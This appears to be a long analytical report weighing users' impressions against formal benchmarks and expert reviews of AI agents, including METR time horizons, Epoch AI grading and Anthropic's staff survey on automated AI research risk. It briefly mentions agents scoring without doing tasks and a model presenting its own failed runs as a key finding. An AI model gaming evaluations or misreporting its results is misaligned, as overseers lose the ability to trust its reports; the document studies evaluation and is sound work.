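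The later samples mainly help catch a change for the worse. Suppose a software update makes 5% of prescriptions wrong. A physician who checks 100 at random has more than a 99% chance of seeing at least one error. If the update affects only one patient in 1,000, the chance is about 10%.

Utah sets stricter requirements where mistakes could do more harm. Another company in its programme, Legion, uses AI to handle prescription renewals and must pass patients with signs of mania or suicidal thoughts to a human. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must review its first 250 requests in advance and agree with more than 98% of them, then review the next 1,000 afterwards and agree with more than 99%. Finding no errors in all 1,250 would put the error rate below 0.24%.

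Even a perfect record in the acne pilot would not show that the AI's prescriptions made patients better off. Acne comes and goes, and the pilot has no comparison group, so patients whose skin clears up might have done just as well with a cream from the pharmacy. Physicians who agree with a prescription are judging whether it was reasonable, and they and the AI could both be wrong. Fadul would like to extend the app to patients as young as 13 and sees promise for AI in treating influenza and urinary tract infections. Results from 600 adults with acne would provide some evidence about teenagers with acne but almost none about treating either infection.

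## Do formal tests of AI agents predict better than users' impressions?

Federal crash reports cover self-driving cars but not agents that write code or issue refunds, so most of the systematic evidence about those agents comes from benchmarks. These benchmarks give agents jobs to carry out, not just questions to answer. In one called APEX-Agents, investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?*, each task has a prompt, a set of files and applications that imitates an office computer, and a rubric for grading the result. Many of the files are irrelevant, so the agent has to find the ones it needs. In tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024, the agent talks to a simulated customer, searches a database, and changes bookings or issues refunds.

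An agent's test score depends on the setup as well as the model. Testers connect the model to a "scaffold", which is software that gives it tools and passes back the results, and they limit how long it can work. METR tries out scaffolds on a few practice tasks before running its main test, so that a model doesn't fail because of a bad setup. Early critics of GPT-3 often didn't try out setups before testing it.

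### Once or every time

An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks has about a 66% chance of completing eight independent tasks (0.95⁸). To have a 95% chance of completing all eight, it would need to succeed on 99.4% of tasks. Yao and colleagues measured this kind of consistency in their tau-bench benchmark with pass^k, or success on all of k attempts.

Testers estimate pass^2, the chance that an agent succeeds in both of two runs of a task, by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in four out of five runs, then both runs succeeded in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate for that task is 60%. The testers then average the estimates over all the tasks.

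Agents with the same average score can have very different values of pass^k, as these three invented ones show.

| Agent | Succeeds on one attempt | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Always succeeds on a third, never on a third, half the time on the rest | 50% | 67% | 33% |

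If an agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, a user who learns which tasks it can do can rely on it completely for those, whereas an agent that succeeds unpredictably needs checking every time. Real agents can show both patterns. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user can therefore learn a lot about one job from a few attempts at it, but very little about other jobs of the same length.

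Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability score had risen only slightly, but they deliberately left accuracy out of the score, so it doesn't measure how often an agent succeeds. One component is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 both for an agent that always succeeds and for one that always fails. If an agent improved from no successes to four in five, this component would fall from 1 to 0.36. Agents could therefore complete far more tasks than they did two years ago while the reliability score barely changed. For someone who needs every job done correctly, pass^k is more useful.

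Their tests did reveal weaknesses that an ordinary user might not notice. The researchers reworded each instruction five ways without changing its meaning and simulated technical faults such as time-outs. Most agents handled the faults well, but many were sensitive to the wording, which someone who always phrases requests the same way would rarely discover. The researchers also asked agents how confident they were after each task. Newer models' confidence was closer to their success rates, but on the general-assistant tasks it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than older models' confidence did.

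### Tasks measured in human hours

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measurement of AI agents. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt a set of tasks, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve has roughly this form:

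P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Suppose an agent has a 12-hour horizon and β is 1. It would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks but reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. A long time horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent is ready to work without supervision.

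A time horizon measures how long a task takes a human, so the four hours Shumer's agent worked while he was away don't mean it has a four-hour horizon. METR's human testers are also new to each project, so someone who knows the code might finish much sooner.

The estimates are least precise for the best models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which took humans about 30 hours, so METR had little basis for an upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change the estimate to eight or 20 hours. METR could add longer tasks, but at its minimum rate of $50 an hour, paying one person to attempt a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

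The long-term trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

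In May 2026 METR warned that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, such as designing a new test for AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but they rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

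No program can check whether a test design is useful, so METR had to ask its own experts. As agents take on work that programs can't check, formal evaluation will depend more on the same sort of opinion that users give, although METR still chooses the tasks in advance and counts every result.

### Where high scores mislead

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that scores can exceed practical usefulness. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs and requests from open-source projects, counts a code change as correct if it passes automated tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into such projects, to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

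Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader.

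Some rejections were for poor style, but in others the change broke different code or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, since each had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may be smaller now. The 68% figure is also a reason for caution about expert impressions, because maintainers rejected almost a third of the human work that their own projects had accepted.

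Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. METR scored its original tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a typical test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that none of the models METR tested at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are old, but a gap remains. Newsroom America describes a November 2026 post in which OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. OpenAI sells those models, so reporting this goes against its interest.

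Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the size of the gap. At an 80% success rate, he found that METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores and because employees may give AI the jobs they find hardest. But these errors would have to be very large to explain the whole difference.

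A model can also score well because it has seen the answers. SWE-bench takes its problems from public projects, where the accepted fixes are online and can easily end up in training data. A model that has memorized a fix will pass the test but may not be able to fix a new bug. METR keeps some of its tasks private for this reason. Developers can still train on similar tasks, which *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares to teaching a student to the SAT. Agents also sometimes get the score without doing the task, so METR's reviewers look for this and correct the results.

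Other faults in tests make AI look worse than it is. According to Rabanser and colleagues, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in tau-bench contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key. When they used only the other 26, the models' accuracy rose significantly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes coding tests that can reject a valid solution because they were written to check one particular fix.

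Finally, a test becomes less useful for comparing models once they all score near the maximum. On MMLU, an exam covering subjects from history to law, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there is almost no room left to improve. Someone who used each of those models for an afternoon would have learned more than someone who compared their MMLU scores.

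### Who noticed first

The dates only partly support many programmers' belief that they noticed the improvement in coding agents in late 2025 before it showed up in formal tests. The table compares users' verdicts from earlier in this report with the publication dates of METR's estimates.

| Model | User's verdict | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Benioff, November 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
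| Claude Opus 4.5 | Willison, January 2026 | 19 December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Shumer, within days of its release on 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 |

Benioff was more than two months ahead of METR, but he was praising Gemini in general, not its coding. METR had already published its figure for one of the November models when Willison wrote that they had crossed an invisible line. He and others may well have noticed the change in November, but later recollections are weaker evidence than a dated post. AI companies also publish their own benchmark scores when they release a model, so users are usually ahead only of independent tests.

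Shumer is the best example of a user who was early and right. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, the previous leader. The interval is wide, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the result supports Shumer's impression that the new models were much better.

Users can also notice a sudden change in an agent's usefulness while its test scores rise steadily. Suppose each job the agent gets right saves a programmer an hour, and each one it gets wrong wastes two. At a 60% success rate she loses an average of 12 minutes per job, and at 75% she saves 15. A test would show a 15-point improvement, much like the one before it, but a tool that had been wasting her time would now be worth using every day. When users say that a model has suddenly become much better, they may be right about their own work even if the model has improved no faster than usual.

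Sometimes a test misses a difference that users can easily see. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet as obviously more capable than GPT-4, which came out 15 months earlier. Yet METR's confidence intervals for the two models overlap substantially.

These cases don't show that early impressions are generally right. Enthusiasts greet most major releases with excitement, so when a model really is much better, some are bound to say so before tests show it. Their less accurate verdicts are easier to forget. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space had already used more than 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) trying it on practical work. It called Astra one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers".

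Astra's software engineering looked weaker in formal tests. Astra ranked first overall on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. But Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored 164 on the software part, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) later found a similar pattern in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, using 206 tasks they built with 14 specialised partners. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall, but they called it bad at software engineering.

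A model can rank second and still be a capable engineer, so these scores don't refute Latent Space's verdict. A mistake that Hong and colleagues observed is harder to reconcile with "fully capable". They asked Astra to run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set the length limit for the models' answers so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Latent Space had good evidence of what Astra could do, but weaker evidence that it could work without someone checking its work.

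Users' impressions have also been wrong about time saved, as METR's first productivity trial showed.

### Forecasts from test results

Measurements give forecasters a trend to extend, but their forecasts have often been too low. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used its data to predict that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She put the chance that it would exceed 40 hours at one in five. In early March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already felt much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with ten months of the year left. She had also been impressed by agents that built a web browser and a C compiler (which turns code into a working program). The results weren't perfect, but those jobs would take a person weeks or months, far longer than the agents' measured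 time horizons.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* is a similar case. It measures the time horizon of models working without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers' median forecast was that these horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September they estimated Astra's at 15 to 40 minutes, though their tasks had become too easy for a confident estimate.

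Cotra's forecast was too low, while Naam complains that METR-style forecasts are far too high. Both can be true because Cotra was predicting how well AI would do on METR's tasks, and Naam was comparing such predictions with how well it does at work inside AI companies. Benchmark scores can rise faster than forecasters expect and still overstate how useful the models are.

### Expert judgment with fixed tasks

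Some evaluators try to combine a user's knowledge of the work with systematic testing. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho proposed choosing real tasks that people do regularly, judging how well AI does them, and repeating this as models improve. He tried this with tasks from his own job, and AI failed all of them.

Epoch AI then extended the idea to tasks from across the organisation, including graphic design and planning research. Its staff grade the results by hand, using the standards they apply to human colleagues. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that Astra and Fable 5.1 each met 65% of the requirements on average. They still counted this as failure because they would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

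A model can meet most of a task's requirements on average and still rarely complete the task. Suppose a task has ten independent requirements, all essential. A model that meets each one 65% of the time would complete the task about 1% of the time. If it met each one 82% of the time, it would complete the task about 14% of the time.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index, but Fable's work scored 82% and Astra's 65%. The graders saw weaknesses that an index can't show, such as a tendency to rely on first attempts and difficulty picking out the most important findings.

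This is good evidence about Epoch AI's work, but it comes from one small organisation with high standards. The graders were judging software that might replace part of their own jobs, which could make them stricter. Epoch AI also drops tasks once AI can do them. It removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Dropping such tasks is sensible for tracking progress, but someone who hears only that models fail every remaining task will underestimate what they can do.

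The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, and an agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in the first round. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models do substantially better. Comparing the AI's work with a professional's also helps correct for harsh judges, as the comparison with human-written changes did in METR's study of maintainers.

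MIT FutureTech, a research group, took the same approach on a much larger scale, collecting about 17,000 evaluations from workers. If the evaluations were independent, chance would shift an overall success rate by less than one percentage point. But a large sample can't correct for standards that all the workers share. If they tend to accept work that reads well but contains hidden errors, the measured success rate will be too high.

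In *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), MIT FutureTech disputes the idea that AI will overtake workers in sudden surges. METR's data had suggested that models can go from almost never succeeding at a kind of task to almost always succeeding within a few years. If progress comes in surges, a worker who finds AI useless for her job today may be badly wrong in two years, whereas more gradual progress should give her more warning through her own use.

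### Which method did better

Users have been better at quickly noticing that a new model is a big improvement, and at judging whether it helps with a job they know well. Formal tests have been better for ranking models on the same tasks and measuring progress over several years. They are also the only practical way to find out how often an agent fails across many kinds of work, provided the tasks resemble that work and the agent attempts each one several times.

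Neither formal tests nor users' impressions have been good at predicting when an AI agent can do a job without supervision. Users have tended to infer too much from impressive successes, and readers of benchmarks from high scores. Expert grading of fixed, realistic tasks has the best record so far, though the evidence comes from only a few studies. In November 2026, a company choosing between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would have learned more from Epoch AI's graders than from its index, especially if the company's work was similar to Epoch AI's.

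## Can AI companies rely on staff experience to rule out dangerous capabilities?

AI companies also use their staff's experience to judge whether their models are becoming dangerous. One worry is that a model could do AI research by itself and speed up the development of new models so much that nobody could check them properly. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for this risk if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

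When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its automated tests could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. In one test, the model had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. According to the system card, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey was also the main evidence about automated research in that month's *Risk Report* (2026), in which Anthropic judged the risk of a catastrophe from such research to be very low.

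Anthropic had good reasons to ask its staff, who had used the model on long, untidy projects unlike any of the tests. They reported that it struggled to revise its plans and lost track of large codebases, but that with some help it sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in under a day. Anthropic thought that studying real work might eventually be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks.

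### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked 16 people in a survey whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had said it was likely or already possible. Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

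METR examined this evidence in spring 2026 and objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic contacted them. The accurate result was 15 negative answers and one missing.

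The follow-up makes a big difference to how strong the survey looks. Suppose 60% of staff would say "yes" about a model that could replace a researcher, and 20% would say it about a model that couldn't. If the answers are independent, five yeses out of 16 have a likelihood ratio of (0.6 ÷ 0.2)⁵ × (0.4 ÷ 0.8)¹¹, or about 0.12, for the claim that the model can do it. With no yeses, the ratio is 0.5¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000. Moderate evidence against the capability has become overwhelming, although nobody has run a new test. (The answers aren't really independent, because all 16 people used the same model at the same company.)

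Anthropic may well have been right that the five had misunderstood the question. But it contacted only people whose answers implied higher risk, so the corrections could only lower the apparent risk. Some of the other 11 might also have misunderstood. METR called this a minor issue. It had seen summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone.

METR was more concerned about the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so 16 people who each saw a 40% chance would have ticked the same box as 16 who each saw a 0.1% chance. A company can't conclude from that answer that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

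The wording may also have encouraged negative answers. Staff could see from the survey's title which safety level was at issue, and from its opening line that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the wording and the small sample as minor problems.

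METR considered poor calibration a significant problem. In its own trial, developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR especially doubted that staff could estimate how much better scaffolding would improve a model they had barely used. The 427-fold speedup supports that doubt, since changing the scaffold more than doubled the result.

METR's other major objection was that a model could be dangerous without crossing the threshold. For example, AI might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results, while people only decide what to investigate. That wouldn't fully replace a researcher, but it could still make research much faster.

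METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. This public record is strong evidence, because many people had the chance to find such a case and one verifiable case would have shown that the model could do it. But a company doesn't have this evidence when it decides whether to release a model, and it never will for a model it keeps internal.

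### When understatement is the dangerous mistake

In most of this report's examples, the harmful mistake is trusting AI too much. A driver who overrates her car, for example, may crash. But if a company's staff underrate its model, the company may use or release it without the safeguards it needs. Some evidence that is good enough for choosing a product is therefore much too weak for ruling out dangerous capabilities.

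Failing to get a model to do something is weak evidence that it can't, as GPT-3's early testers showed. Sixteen people who have never seen Opus 4.6 do a researcher's whole job may just not have found the right way to set it up, and Anthropic needs to know whether anyone could get it to do that job.

This also affects whom to ask. Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on its heaviest users, but for Opus 4.6 it chose to include a wider range of staff. They estimated that the model made them 2.5 times as productive on average, with a median of 2 times. A forum thread started by wunan quotes an earlier survey of power users in which the median was also 2 but the mean was over 3. Anthropic argues that heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate, which is a good reason to include other staff when estimating how much AI helps the company as a whole. But the heaviest users are the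 most useful people to ask when ruling out a capability, because they are the most likely to have discovered it. Anthropic could report the two groups separately.

Staff might also prefer an answer that spares their employer extra work. That incentive was weak in this case, because crossing the threshold would have required a level of security Anthropic already had in place and a report it had already promised to write on the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own.

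The survey is somewhat more convincing if respondents tend to exaggerate what AI does for them, because they still said it can't replace a junior colleague. But this holds only if they tend to exaggerate on this question too. METR's trial measured beliefs about time saved, and someone can overestimate how much time AI saves them while underestimating what three months of engineering would add.

### Designing a staff survey

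METR recommended that Anthropic let staff give any percentage, or at least add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". It also wanted a larger sample, neutral wording, and a description of how much access each person had to the model and for how long. Access matters because sixteen people who used a model for an afternoon might all agree and still know very little about it.

Anthropic could fix other problems just as easily. It didn't decide in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold, so it had to interpret the result after seeing it. It could also question everyone again, or a random sample, instead of only the people who gave worrying answers. And it could ask separately about partial automation. A person who says that the model can't replace a researcher might also say that it now runs most of her experiments, which the company would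 need to know.

Staff could also report what they have tried. "I gave it four projects, each a week long, and it finished one" is more useful than an opinion about whether it could finish such projects, because colleagues can inspect the work and repeat the attempt with a better scaffold.

Even a well-designed survey may detect a change too late. METR therefore suggested tracking earlier signs of faster progress, such as the company's spending on different research inputs and improvements in how efficiently its methods use computing power.

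### Staff estimates after Opus 4.6

Staff estimates rose quickly over the following months. For its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in staff productivity and said this was consistent with its internal experience. By the second quarter of 2026, its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In informal polls in October, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

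These figures measure different things, as the table shows.

| When (2026) | What was estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| February | Staff productivity with Opus 4.6 (median) | 2 times |
| April | Staff productivity with Mythos Preview | 4 times |
| April to June | Code per engineer | 8 times |
| August | Speed of Anthropic's research (public report) | Under 2 times |
| October | Staff speed with the best internal model | 12 times |
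| November | Rate at which Anthropic's models improve (METR) | About 2 times |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Code is also only part of research. Suppose coding and all other work matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of their product. Eight times the code, with nothing else changed, would then multiply research output by √8, or about 2.8. If half the code is padding or wasn't worth writing, the multiplier falls to √4, or 2.

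The safety organisation Redwood Research also doubted the fourfold figure. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would do just as well without AI if each employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including thinking and meetings. Redwood considered this equivalence very unlikely. Staff may have been thinking of their speed on particular tasks, which would fit METR's survey of technical workers, who reported larger gains in speed than in value.

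### The August report and METR's estimate

In August 2026 Anthropic published another risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic also said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this than before because its tests were saturating.

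The private version was less reassuring. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

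Both statements, like the survey's "under 50%" box, give only which side of a threshold the central estimate falls on. When an estimate is this uncertain, the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is much more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

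METR based this on a much deeper investigation, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes work equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, including about 15 interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

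Brinsa reports that employees voted in the staff polls with emoji reactions on Slack, and that METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Colleagues can see one another's reactions on Slack, so the votes may not be independent. The interviews were more useful for explaining how AI might speed up research. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup.

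The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. After October 2025, the company's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speedup may not apply to messier work.

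METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup, but Anthropic's staff couldn't agree on the share.

### Twelve times and two times

Cotra, who took no part in her METR colleagues' investigation, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that staff could be 12 times as fast while models improve only twice as fast. Models improve partly because researchers find better methods and partly because companies train them with more computing power. If each source used to contribute half of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, researchers must find better methods three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2).

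Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their work and the experiments matter equally, finding methods at three times the rate without extra computing power requires nine times (3²) as much work from the researchers. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must be speeding researchers up about tenfold, which she notes is surprisingly close to the 12 times that staff report.

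METR's uncertainty makes the agreement less impressive. By the same arithmetic, before adjusting for harder ideas, progress at 1.3 times the old rate would require researchers to be 2.6 times as fast, while progress at 3 times the old rate would require them to be 25 times as fast. METR's estimate is consistent with the polls, but also with much smaller and much larger gains.

Staff were still right that something had changed, and some outsiders had expected much less. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This was partly because outsiders could see only the models Anthropic released, and the acceleration is much clearer when the unreleased ones are included. Although the exact numbers were doubtful, Anthropic would have been foolish to ignore its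 employees' reports. A sharp rise in the numbers staff reported was a good reason to investigate, but a poor basis for declaring whether a threshold had been crossed.

### The missing evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

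METR could disclose where redactions mattered to its conclusions, and it took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It was also in a stronger position than in the spring, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but didn't. But readers still have to trust an expert's account of evidence they haven't seen, much as they do with Shumer's account of his apps.

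A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but couldn't give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The company's agreement adds only a little evidence for those conclusions, because admitting to rapid acceleration invites regulation but also signals to investors that Anthropic's technology is improving fast.

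### Biology

Companies also have to judge whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They ask experts for their impressions here too, but they can run trials that measure what people accomplish with a model's help.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked experts with doctorates to write plans for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte, a consulting firm, designed the task and the scoring. Plans written with the model's help contained an average of 6.6 critical failures out of 18, far above the danger threshold of 1.8. Anthropic had originally set the threshold at 4.5 and changed it after consulting experts. Making a test easier to pass would normally be a reason for suspicion, but Opus 4.6 passed under either threshold.

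The comparison between models is harder to interpret because the group using the older Opus 4.5 had four days for the task and the Opus 4.6 group had three. Plans from the Opus 4.5 group averaged only 5.6 critical failures, so the newer model looked slightly less helpful. Opus 4.6 was the first of Anthropic's models to pass the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology set. More than a dozen experts who probed the model found it useful for fast, broad research, but also overconfident and prone to inventing citations.

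Hong and colleagues (2026), a different team from Epoch AI's, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. AI made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. As with the patients who consulted chatbots, users can't necessarily apply what a model knows.

That result is reassuring about beginners, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. If 10% of novices would succeed without AI and 20% with it, a trial with 153 people in two equal groups would detect that difference less than half the time. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the same month that Hong and colleagues published their results.

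## How can a personal report be weighed and improved?

Few people who hear that an AI agent works can run a 153-participant trial to check, but they can usually estimate how much the report should change their minds. If they use the agent themselves, they can also keep records that would persuade someone else.

To weigh a report, the reader first needs an exact claim, such as "this agent completes 99% of the jobs our office would give it, without help". The reader then names a rival hypothesis, the most plausible way for the claim to be false. If the rival is that the agent never works, a single success refutes it and makes the claim seem much better supported than it is. A more realistic rival is that the agent completes 90% of the jobs, in which case someone has to check everything it does. The reader then works out the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report would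 be if the claim were true than if this rival were true. That calculation has to allow for how the user chose the tasks, how the report reached the reader and, if other people agree, whether they tested the agent themselves.

### Twenty successes in twenty tasks

Suppose an executive says that he gave an agent 20 tasks and it completed all of them. If they were typical of the office's work, and independent of one another, then:

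P(20 successes, if 99% reliable) = 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

P(20 successes, if 90% reliable) = 0.90²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The likelihood ratio is about 6.7, which would raise a 20% belief in the claim to 63%.

But the executive probably tried tasks he knew well, and even the worse agent would usually succeed on those. Suppose the rivals predict success rates of 99.5% and 98% on familiar tasks. The probabilities of a perfect score are then 0.90 and 0.67, so the ratio falls to about 1.4 and the 20% belief rises only to 25%.

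Selective reporting has a similar effect. Perhaps ten executives each tried 20 tasks, and the company newsletter interviewed one with a perfect score. Or perhaps this executive left out two failures because he blamed them on his own prompts. The table shows how much each possibility matters.

| How the perfect score came about | Probability if 99% reliable | Probability if 90% reliable | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
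|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical tasks, every failure counted | 82% | 12% | 6.7 | 63% |
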